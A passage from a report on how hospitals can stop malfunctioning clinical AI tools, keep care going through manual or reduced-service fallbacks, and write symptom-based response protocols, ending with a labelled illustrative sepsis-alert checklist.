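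Front-line hospital workers should be able to reject any output, and stop the tool for their own patients or ward, without asking permission. They are the most likely to see the problem. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of the Chicago health system Rush, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that he needs front-line staff to report when an AI tool goes wrong. Their authority to stop tools should exclude the few, such as ventilators, that are dangerous to stop without help.

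Stopping a tool everywhere affects wards that the worker cannot see, so someone with a wider view should make that decision. This works only if that person answers, so the hospital needs a named decision-maker and a deputy for every shift. It also needs a limit, based on the time condition, on how long staff wait for an answer.

Suppose a failure will harm patients on other wards 60 minutes after it starts. Staff take 20 minutes to notice it, and switching the tool off takes 10, which leaves less than 30 minutes for the decision. Under one possible rule, staff call the tool's owner, then the deputy after 5 minutes, and the senior nurse on duty may stop the tool everywhere if nobody has decided after 15. Without that last step, the tool would keep running if nobody answered the phone.

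The decision-maker should also confirm that they received the call and say what will happen next. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

### Needless stops and delay

A simple comparison shows why the authority should differ by level. Let p be the chance that the tool really is faulty, D the harm that a prompt stop would prevent, and N the harm that a needless stop would cause. Stopping is the better choice when

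**p × D > (1 − p) × N**

If only one stop in 18 is correct, as in the earlier calculation, stopping is worthwhile when D is more than 17 times N. Rejecting a dose that looks dangerous easily passes this test, because a needless rejection does little harm. Stopping a tool across a hospital may not pass, so the decision-maker can reasonably ask for more evidence. A short stop does less harm than a long one, so if the owner can check the tool within 15 minutes, staff can justify stopping it on a weaker suspicion.

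The available evidence suggests that people more often stop a system too late or not at all. Perez examined 1,213 incidents in which an AI system was central to the harm. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of these cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but 506 cases lacked the legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping, and 126 lacked the technology. In cases involving agents, the technology was more often what was missing (30 of 35).

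These figures have several weaknesses. The database collects failures, so it probably leaves out many successful stops. It is also one of the two databases that Wang and colleagues used, so the studies are not independent. Two language models classified the incidents and agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases; Perez resolved the rest. He also counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a gap in legal authority, which enlarges that group. The result for agents is more relevant to a hospital and suggests that giving nurses the authority to stop an agent achieves little if the product has no working stop control.

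People sometimes fail to stop a system even when they have a working control and full authority to use it. Airline pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that people need to be told they are allowed and expected to stop the machine.

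Easy access invites misuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways fine people for this. A hospital can record who stopped a tool and ask why, but it should not penalise honest mistakes, because staff who fear blame will wait before stopping a tool.

Someone outside the hospital may also stop a tool. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access did not return until 1 July. A hospital whose vendor relied on either model would have had no say in the decision. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that such a shutdown could disrupt work overnight.

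### What EU law requires

Two articles of the EU AI Act divide responsibility for stopping a high-risk AI system between the company that provides it and the organisation that uses it. Most clinical AI tools count as high-risk, according to *The EU AI Act*.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the user, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

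These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage. The later one covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which should include most AI medical devices. Hospitals will probably still be using many of the tools they buy now when the duties begin, so they already have reason to ask for a stop control.

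Even then, the law will leave much of the protocol to the hospital. Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need or when the system may resume. Of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies he reviewed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation.

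### Designing the stop before launch

Some American health systems have started to settle these questions before they launch a tool, according to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health in Indiana and other health technology leaders (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). Parkview also sorts its tools into high, medium and low risk before launch (Becker's Hospital Review, *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*). Organizations could use a similar ranking to decide which tools need all five levels of control and which need only an off switch.

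Awesome Capital (2026), a blog and therefore a weak source, reports that administrative agents at UCHealth in Colorado have full logs, strict permissions, an immediate kill switch and no access to ordering. The last restriction may be the most valuable, because an agent that cannot place orders leaves no orders behind when it stops.

WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania, uses an AI agent that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that WellSpan keeps the agent's tasks narrow and has a person review every interaction before giving it more autonomy. If each review took one minute, the reviews would take more than 2,300 hours a month. WellSpan will probably want to review fewer calls as it trusts the agent more, and it will then depend more on someone noticing a bad call and being able to stop the next one.

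## Keeping the work going without the system

When an AI tool is stopped, staff have five main ways to continue its work: do the task by hand, use a simpler rule or an older tool, switch to a second supplier, offer a reduced service, or send the work elsewhere. They can also combine these. For example, a hospital can handle urgent cases by hand and postpone the rest.

### What each fallback needs

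| Fallback | Staff and skills | Information and equipment | What it may share with the failed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual work | Enough people who can still do the task unaided | Original charts or scans, paper forms, phones | Wrong or missing data in the patient's record |
| Simpler rule or older tool | Someone who keeps it up to date, and users who know its limits | A printed chart, or old software on a working computer | The same data feed, or a setting that the new tool changed |
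| Second supplier | IT staff who can switch over, and users who know the second product | A contract, access rights and results from tests on local cases | The same underlying model, cloud service or network |
| Reduced service | A senior clinician who decides what can wait | A current list of patients and how urgent each one is | An order of urgency that the failed tool produced |
| Diversion elsewhere | People to arrange transfers, and spare staff at the other site | An agreement, transport and records that can travel | The same tool or the same faulty update |

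Faults that affect both the AI and the person working without it are easy to overlook. In the painkiller example, the record gives the patient's weight as 154, in pounds. A nurse who looks up 154 on a dosing chart in kilograms repeats the AI's mistake. She has to check the unit or weigh the patient.

An older tool is attractive because staff already know it, but somebody has to maintain it. Knight Capital's Power Peg function had been out of use for nine years when it started trading again. A printed dosing chart poses a similar but smaller risk if the ward has changed the strength of the drug it stocks since the chart was printed.

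Reducing services is often the most realistic choice in a long outage. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), which draws on experts from American teaching hospitals, warns that paper-based work far exceeds what staff can process. It suggests limiting services, cancelling elective procedures and using outside contractors such as laboratories. It also notes that licensing rules limit a hospital's use of outside staff, so a plan that relies on temporary pharmacists may fail when an outage happens.

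### A fallback that exists only on paper

A hospital could fill in the whole table and still be unable to carry out anything in it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) makes this argument about British financial firms. Shelby points out that most AI rules cover whether a system is safe, fair, accurate and well documented, while a separate body of financial regulation covers whether a service can continue when one of its parts fails. He uses the term "resilience gap" for the situation where a firm satisfies the AI rules but depends on a single AI supplier and has no rehearsed way to carry on without it.

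One classification groups AI systems by how easily a firm could do without them. A system is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over in an acceptable time, and degradable if the service could fall back on manual work or a simple set of rules. It is irreducible if the service would stop without it.

A system can move from degradable to irreducible without anyone changing the paperwork. In one of Shelby's invented cases, a firm uses an AI assistant for customer queries, with a staffed call centre as the fallback, and then cuts the call centre to save money. Its plan still names the call centre, but the remaining staff can't handle the calls. In another case, a firm replaces the fixed rules that flagged suspicious payments with an AI model and then retires the rules, so it has nothing to go back to.

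Shelby concludes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". For a manual fallback to count, the firm needs people on shift who can still do the work without the AI and who practise it often enough to keep that ability. If any of these conditions is not met, he treats the fallback as fictional and the system as irreducible.

Shelby's argument is logically persuasive, but his cases are illustrations, and he does not measure how many firms have fallbacks that exist only on paper. The argument also applies to hospitals, which have even more reason than banks to count the people they would need. A bank can sometimes close a service for an afternoon, but an emergency department has to see whoever arrives.

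### How fast a queue builds

Counting starts with how much longer the work takes. Suppose that 10 scans an hour arrive in a radiology department, and that one reader with an AI tool needs 6 minutes for each. She can just keep up. Without the tool she needs 9 minutes, so she reads 6.7 scans an hour. The queue grows by the difference:

**scans waiting = (scans arriving per hour − scans read per hour) × hours**

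After 4 hours, about 13 scans are waiting ((10 − 6.7) × 4). At 9 minutes each, they take two hours to read, so a scan that arrives then waits two hours if the reader takes them in order. That is all the time allowed for an urgent scan in the earlier example, so a slowdown of three minutes per scan uses it up in half a shift.

These numbers are invented, and real scans arrive in bunches, which makes some queues longer. But the assumed slowdown is not extreme, since the emergency radiologist mentioned earlier takes at least two-thirds longer to write a report himself than to check an AI-written one.

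The department can respond in several ways. In the table, two of the 10 scans each hour are urgent:

| Response | Scans waiting after 4 hours | Wait for a scan that arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, in order of arrival | 13 | 2 hours |
| One reader, urgent scans first | 13, nearly all routine | Under 20 minutes if urgent, nearly 3 hours if routine |
| A second reader joins after 2 hours | None | Almost none |
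| Clinics postpone 4 routine scans an hour | None | Almost none, but 16 patients need a new date |

The priority rule keeps urgent patients within their time limit without extra staff, though it does not shorten the queue. Someone must know which scans are urgent without the AI. If the reader spends a minute on each new scan deciding whether it is urgent, she reads only 5.6 an hour, and about 18 are waiting after 4 hours. It is better for the doctor who requests the scan to mark it as urgent.

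Extra staff help most when they come early. With one reader, the queue grows by 3.3 scans an hour, and with two it shrinks by the same amount, so a queue that built up for two hours takes another two to clear after the second reader arrives. Without AI, 10 scans an hour at 9 minutes each require 1.5 readers. A hospital that planned its rota around the AI's speed therefore has to find half of a radiologist's time at short notice, which will interrupt that person's other work.

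The queue also outlasts the outage. When the AI comes back after 4 hours, the reader can handle 10 scans an hour again, but 10 new ones arrive every hour, so the 13 waiting scans stay in the queue until the evening lull or until somebody helps her. A second reader with the AI would clear them in about 80 minutes. If the failure was silent, the department may also have to reread old scans for the look-back. At 9 minutes each, rereading 20 scans takes another three hours.

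### What happens when hospitals lose their computers

Hospitals have more experience with outages of electronic health records than of AI tools. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2017) found 76 events linked to such outages in 80,381 safety reports. The reports covered three years at a large American health system and included planned outages (Davis, *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*). Of the 76 events, 37 concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned ordering or giving medicines. Staff often had trouble identifying patients and passing on clinical information.

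In 35 of the 76 events, the hospital had no outage procedure for the task or staff did not follow it. In 21, staff reportedly carried out the procedure successfully, so following it did not prevent every problem. Safety reports are a poor measure of how often things go wrong, because staff choose what to report and have less time to do so during an outage. They also leave out outages that went well.

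*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) describes a 2016 ransomware attack on a 300-bed American hospital, which lost every computer system for about 48 hours and got them back gradually over the next 48. The laboratory disconnected its analysers from the network and copied orders and results by hand. Tests took 20 minutes longer on average, an increase of 62%.

That figure is weak evidence because it comes from sparse paper records and leaves out the time staff spent getting results to doctors, which they rarely wrote down. Hospital workers who had been through such outages described delays of several hours. The study included interviews with 17 of them, from two hospitals, and their accounts explain the delays better than the average does.

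The laboratory could process about 6,000 tests an hour, and normally only 15% of them, or 900, needed a person. During the outage they all did, and the study concludes that no laboratory could hire enough people for that or even have room for them. Doctors and nurses didn't know about the problem and kept ordering the full range of tests. The workers recommended cutting the workload of highly automated departments and telling the rest of the hospital what to expect. This supports reducing the service, rather than doing all the work by hand, wherever a tool has taken over most of a task.

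Nurses had received no formal training for an outage and turned to senior colleagues who remembered paper records. Those colleagues then had to help the younger staff while caring for their own patients. Some workers knew only part of a procedure and made up the rest, which caused more problems when the next shift took over.

Backup equipment can also go unused because nobody remembers it. Elkind, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Nursing Downtime Preparedness*, describe a Californian teaching hospital that lost its network, and the phones that ran on it, for eight hours on a weekend. Every unit had a red backup phone on a separate line, but these phones had never been used and had no clear labels, and the staff on duty did not remember they existed.

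An outage may also remove checks that staff did not know they relied on. AMC PSO includes a nurse's account of a patient with a blood clot who started warfarin while the record system was down. The system would normally have displayed a warning that one of the patient's other drugs strengthens warfarin. No warning appeared, blood tests came back slowly, and the patient bled internally. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason for hospitals to list everything an AI tool checks in the background before deciding that a manual fallback covers those checks.

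There is some evidence of a wider effect on patients. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which surgical patients who were in hospital during an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room than other patients, or 12 extra minutes on a two-hour operation. They also stayed in hospital 4% longer afterwards.

Much of this should carry over to AI. Manual work is slower, other departments keep sending work at the usual rate, and few people remember the old way. An AI outage should be easier in one respect, because staff can usually still read the patient's chart. But it may be harder in another, because a clinician may have to make a judgement that the tool has been making for her. Nurses who go back to paper still know how to care for their patients and mainly lose a way of recording and finding information. After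 a silent failure, staff also have to look back at the cases it may have affected.

### When the same failure hits everyone

Diversion and second suppliers help only if somebody else is still working. On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each one in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see which networks stopped responding (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

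They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to records and scans, and systems that monitor babies during labour. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas. Among the services whose recovery they could time, 58% came back within six hours and about 8% took more than two days.

A service that does not answer a network scan from outside may still work inside the hospital, and the sample contained only hospitals that use one company's record software. Tully and colleagues did not measure harm to patients. CrowdStrike's update was not an AI failure, but it shows how one supplier's mistake can disable a third of the hospitals in a sample on the same morning. A hospital that planned to divert patients to its neighbour might have found the neighbour disabled too. An AI vendor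 that updates all its customers at once could cause a similar problem, though a network scan would not detect a silent fault.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all failed at about the same time. Outages of single services are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* puts the overlapping disruption at two to three hours, but full recovery took longer. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says ChatGPT's trouble started at 10:58 a.m. in New York and all three services were confirmed recovered at 3:38 p.m. That gap is long enough for the queue in the radiology example to build up.

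According to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*, OpenAI blamed a routing error, xAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre, and Anthropic said it had found and fixed the problem. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders cannot see.

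Cursor, a coding tool, also went down despite using models from several companies, and blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. A second supplier still helps when only one company fails, which is the usual case, but it can't be the final backup for work that must not stop, such as a hospital's.

Switching also takes preparation. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC told ITPro that, as far as he knows, users can't simply transfer login details or the state of a conversation from one model to another. He suggests keeping local copies of prompts and outputs. A hospital would also need to test the second model on its own cases beforehand. Staff who switch to a model that nobody has tried on their charts are improvising, as Knight's engineers did.

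The length of an outage matters as much as its reach. A ward can get through three hours on overtime and goodwill, but *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average outage after a successful cyberattack on a hospital at more than 24 days. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted 19 days. Over weeks, staff need rest, temporary workers need training, and the clinics' backlog grows from the 16 scans postponed on the first afternoon to several hundred. A hospital should therefore plan one fallback for the first few hours and another for an outage of several weeks, when it should offer a smaller service that it can sustain.

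### Whether staff can still do the work

Competence is the hardest of Shelby's conditions to check, because people may lose a skill without noticing. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only the examinations that doctors did without such software at four Polish centres that had introduced it.

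Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 16 or as high as 105.

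In this observational study, the researchers compared two periods in existing records, so something other than the AI may have changed between them. Sánchez lists shifts over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. The mix matters because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. An analysis that took age and sex into account still linked exposure to AI with lower detection (odds ratio 0.69), which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out unrecorded differences. The Decoder also reports that the study covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors.

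Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively without the AI because they had got used to waiting for a prompt. Experienced doctors seem unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI partly explained it. A missed adenoma during an outage is the same for the patient whatever the cause, but the cause matters for a fallback because a change in attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

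Other studies suggest that AI can help doctors learn. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes its title from a finding by Okumura and colleagues, which it calls a reassuring signal. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and concluded that AI improved the quality of trainees' later examinations. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain much of the result. The findings of learning and deskilling could also both be right, if prompts teach beginners where to look but make experts less watchful. Prospective trials are better suited to settling this than old records, and Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have run one in Norway with doctors at different levels of experience, reported in *Learning and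 deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI, so nobody can say how large the effect is for scans, medication lists or legal drafting. A hospital can still protect itself. If the 9 minutes per scan in its fallback plan comes from records made before the AI arrived, it describes readers who worked unaided every day. The hospital should time its current readers and check how much they miss, which it can do during scheduled practice without AI.

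## Writing the protocol

Once a hospital has chosen its triggers, first actions, decision-makers and fallbacks, it has to write them down in a form that tired people can follow in a hurry. Most advice on this comes from aviation. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener's NASA study, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), covers the routine lists that airline crews read on every flight, so its advice transfers less directly to failures. Two later guides cover emergencies: *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (2006), by the NASA psychologist Barbara Burian, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's CAP 676. All three rely mainly on accidents, observation and expert judgement, and much less on experiments comparing layouts.

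### What goes on the page

A protocol's title should describe what staff can see, because they will look for the protocol before they know the cause of the failure. A nurse can find "Sepsis alerts silent or erratic", but she would have to diagnose the fault to know to look under "Predictive model degradation". Cockpit checklists often repeat the wording of the warning light for the same reason.

The condition that triggers the protocol comes right after the title. Boeing's emergency checklists briefly state their condition there, so a pilot who has opened the wrong checklist finds out before doing anything.

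Memory items come next, and they should include only actions that can't wait while somebody fetches the page. Stopping a pump that is overdosing a patient is a memory item, but telephoning the pharmacy is not. The page should still list the memory items so that someone can check that the team did them.

Each line should contain one action, because someone interrupted after the first of two actions can easily lose their place and skip the second. Degani and Wiener also advised putting the most critical items near the top, where an interruption is least likely to cut them off. They wanted crews to answer each item with the actual setting, such as the angle of the flaps, not just "checked". In a hospital, "Write the time you switched off: ____" is better than "Switch-off time noted" because people have to look at a clock to fill it in.

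A page with many branches is hard to follow. In *The effect of two cognitive aid designs on team functioning*, Marshall and colleagues (2016) had 24 anaesthesia teams each manage three simulated cases of severe allergic reaction, one without a written aid, one with a straight list and one with a branching chart. The teams worked together better with the straight list than with the branching chart or no aid. The study measured teamwork, so it doesn't show that more patients would have survived, but it is still a good reason to use few branches and put each question on its own line with the possible answers beside it.

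The page should list roles and their telephone numbers rather than people's names, because people change jobs and go on holiday. This works as long as someone on every shift carries the phone.

The protocol should end with a line that makes clear when staff have finished. Degani and Wiener recommended that crews say aloud that the checklist is complete. Without such a line, one nurse may think the ward is still screening patients by hand while another has gone back to relying on the alerts.

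The operating-room crisis checklists from Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston, also include instructions to call for help and ask who will be the crisis manager. In *Does Every Code Need a "Reader"?* (2012), a small simulation study, Burden and colleagues found that doctors in training completed more of the critical steps when someone was assigned to read a written aid to them. A ward may have no one to spare, but the nurse in charge can read while the others act. The trial in which surgical teams missed far fewer steps with checklists shows that pages like these can help, though it did not compare designs.

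### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators concluded that the valve had closed because an indicator lamp in the control room went out, but the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They also concluded from another instrument that the cooling system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water that the reactor needed. Someone stopped the leak by closing a second valve more than two hours later, when the core was already overheating.

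Plants at that time had a separate emergency procedure for each type of accident, such as a coolant leak or a broken steam pipe. Operators had to diagnose the accident before they could choose a procedure, and a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong actions. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission then made plants rewrite their procedures. Its *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1982) called for instructions that would let operators keep the plant safe without first diagnosing the accident.

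In nuclear plants designed by Westinghouse, operators check six safety functions in a fixed order, beginning with whether the reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. A short flowchart for each function ends in a colour. If the colour is red, they go at once to a procedure for restoring that function, whatever caused the problem. The procedures commonly have two columns, one with an action and its expected result, and the other with what to do if that result does not appear.

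After a shutdown, crews at these plants still try to diagnose the problem by working through questions that identify the common accidents, and they follow a specific procedure if one fits. The checks on the six functions protect the plant if the diagnosis is wrong.

There is a strong case for copying this approach when an AI tool first misbehaves. A sepsis tool may stop sending alerts because of a broken laboratory feed, an update, a network fault or an attack, or because no patient has met its alert criteria. A nurse cannot tell which of these has happened and does not need to, because checking patients by hand is the right response to all of them. Classifying the failure first would delay those checks, and a wrong guess could make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

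But a nuclear plant has instruments that measure its safety functions, and an overheating core is dangerous whatever the cause. A silent AI failure may produce no symptoms, in which case a procedure based on symptoms never starts. Symptoms that do appear can look like normal operation, since even a good sepsis tool misses some patients. The right early action can also depend on the cause. Restarting the software may clear a technical fault, but it may also destroy evidence of an attack. Later, staff need to know the cause because it determines how far back they have to search for affected patients.

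Experience in nuclear power also shows that such procedures don't remove the need to think. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) is a study of control-room crews handling difficult simulated emergencies. Even with the newer procedures, crews had to work out what was happening when the written steps did not fully fit the situation.

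No study seems to have compared the two approaches for AI failures. The most sensible arrangement is probably a division of labour like Westinghouse's. Ward staff would get a card based on symptoms, with actions that are safe whatever the cause. Meanwhile, the tool's owner would diagnose the fault using a separate, longer document, and nobody on the ward would restart the software.

### A checklist written for a higher altitude

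A procedure can start from the right symptom and still take too long to complete. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet over New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls and asked the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, to get the checklist for loss of thrust in both engines. According to the NTSB's accident report (2010), Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have time to try several restarts. One step called for a speed of 300 knots to help restart the engines, and Skiles remarked that they did not have it. The crew completed most of the first part but never reached the steps for landing on water.

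They also departed from the checklist. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before Skiles had opened the checklist, which listed that step much later. The NTSB found that this kept the electrical power on and preserved the flight computer's protection against a stall. Sullenberger was choosing where to land while Skiles was still trying to restart the engines.

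The NTSB concluded that the crew's use of the checklist was reasonable because it was the closest match available, and that they would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude. It recommended that manufacturers develop such checklists.

This was one successful flight with a very experienced captain, so it does not prove that people should set procedures aside. Sullenberger did one useful step early and kept flying the plane, as he had done for decades. The more useful lesson is for whoever writes the procedure. A hospital may write its card for a failure that staff discover at once, but they may discover it six hours later, when some patients are already overdue for treatment. The card should start with the patients and cover the software later. If a late discovery would change the first action, that belongs at the top. The card should also let staff skip a step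 that clearly doesn't fit, as long as they tell the person in charge.

### What published health documents contain

The main American guidance does not include a ready-made protocol, and a hospital could follow all of it without having instructions for a nurse when an AI tool's alerts stop. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and companies, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025. It covers seven areas, including governance, monitoring, reporting and training. It calls for hospitals to test their tools regularly and to treat unsafe recommendations or a sharp decline in performance after an update as patient-safety events. It mentions an incident response plan only under data security, for data breaches and similar incidents.

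The guidance is, by its own description, an initial, high-level document, with more detailed playbooks to follow. CHAI (2026) released the playbooks on 27 May, after workshops with more than 150 health AI leaders. They cover eight areas and set out baseline controls that each hospital adapts. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a summary for small clinics, includes incident detection and response among the topics. Its suggested first steps include monitoring alerts, a process for reporting incidents, and paths for escalation and override, all of which are for a manager to set up beforehand. CHAI's risk tool also includes a question about how much time there is to intervene if an output is wrong, so a hospital that has filled it in already has a first estimate of its time budget.

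The third document, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), comes closest to a protocol. Appendix L has an incident-response template that sorts incidents into six categories: model failure, deliberate manipulation, data poisoning, privacy breach, unauthorised action by an agent, and a compromised supplier. For each category, the hospital fills in seven headings, from detection and containment to recovery and review.

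| Part of a protocol | Joint Commission and CHAI | Playbook topics listed by CHAI | Health Sector Coordinating Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Regular monitoring, with no condition that obliges staff to act | Performance alerts | Examples such as a jump in overrides, with the accuracy limit left blank |
| Who may stop the tool | Not covered | Escalation and override paths | Eight leadership or specialist roles, none on a ward |
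| Fallback | Not covered | Not listed | Required for critical work and tested yearly, but not a heading in Appendix L |
| Restart | Not covered | Criteria for retiring a tool | Cause fixed and model tested again |
| Practice | Training in how to use the tools | Training in how to use the tools | Discussion exercise at least once a year |

Appendix L's categories are mostly causes, so someone has to diagnose the incident before choosing a procedure. Nuclear regulators tried to remove the same weakness after Three Mile Island. A sepsis tool that misses patients could belong under model failure, data poisoning or a compromised supplier. The template's example of model failure is a sepsis tool whose sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it detects, falls from 0.85 to 0.60. Among 100 patients with sepsis, it would miss 40 instead of 15. A ward that sees one or two cases a week would probably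 not notice the change for a long time.

The guide is about cybersecurity, where the cause of a failure matters early. It tells hospitals to preserve the model and its logs before any repair, and to revoke the system's access rights if they suspect an intruder. A hospital could give Appendix L to the tool's owner and write a separate card for the ward.

Hospitals have some reason to do this work, though these documents don't legally require it. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen) noted in December 2025 that the Joint Commission had not made its guidance a condition of accreditation, but that courts might still consult it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the week after the playbooks came out, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission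 Launches Certification*.

Small hospitals will find it hardest to fill the gaps. Palmieri and colleagues point out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that only 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own patients. They ask whether thousands of hospitals should each do these checks separately. The same question applies to response cards. Hospitals that use the same sepsis tool could share most of the card's text and change only the telephone numbers, the limits and the local fallback.

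### A specimen for a sepsis-alert tool

The card below is for a tool that monitors patients' records and alerts nurses to possible sepsis. The hospital, telephone numbers and limits are invented. "Score" means NEWS2, a British early-warning score based on breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature.

**ILLUSTRATIVE SPECIMEN. NOT FOR CLINICAL USE.**

**SEPSIS ALERTS SILENT OR ERRATIC**

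Adult wards. For the nurse in charge. Version 3, October 2026.

**Start if any ONE of these is true:**

- **A.** The site coordinator says the test alert has failed.
- **B.** The last two patients treated for sepsis on this ward had no alert.
- **C.** An alert shows a result that differs from the patient's chart.
- **D.** This ward has had five alerts in one hour.

| Line | Do this | If that fails |
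|---|---|---|
| 1 (memory) | Patient looks very ill: ring 2222. | Pull the emergency cord. |
| 2 (memory) | Say: "Sepsis alerts are off. Score your patients by hand." | Tell each nurse in person. |
| 3 | Score first: patients with an alert, an infection, recent surgery or chemotherapy. | Too few nurses: ask for help at line 6. |
| 4 | Photograph the alert screen with the ward phone. | Write down what it shows. |
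| 5 | Switch off sepsis alerts for this ward: Alerts menu, red button. | Tape a note over the alert screen. |
| 6 | Ring the site coordinator: 4410. | No answer in 5 minutes: deputy, 4411. |
| 7 | Ask: "Will you stop the alerts everywhere?" | No decision 15 minutes after the first call: senior nurse on duty, 4412, decides. |
| 8 | Write "SEPSIS ALERTS OFF" and the time on the ward board. | Tell each nurse and doctor in person. |
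| 9 | One hour after starting: check that every patient has a score. | Ring 4410 and ask for more nurses. |
| 10 | Fill in the form on the back: start time, trigger, patients affected. | Leave it for the next nurse in charge. |
| 11 | End of shift: give this card to the next nurse in charge. | Stay until someone takes it. |
| END | Site coordinator says: "Sepsis alerts restored." Say: "Sepsis card complete." | Alerts return without that call: keep scoring by hand. |

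| Score | Do this |
|---|---|
| 7 or more | Ring 2222. |
| 5 or 6, or 3 for any single item | Ring the ward doctor: 4420. |
| 4 or less, but you are worried | Ring the ward doctor: 4420. |
| 4 or less | Score again in 4 hours. |

The title covers both silence and erratic alerts because the first actions are the same. The line beneath it shows who runs the card and where, and the version number lets staff recognise an old copy.

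Trigger A deals with silence, which is surprisingly hard to detect by waiting for alerts. Suppose that 16 wards each average three alerts a day, or two an hour across the hospital. If alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, the expected number of long gaps is

**gaps longer than t hours in a year = alerts in a year × e^(−alerts per hour × t)**

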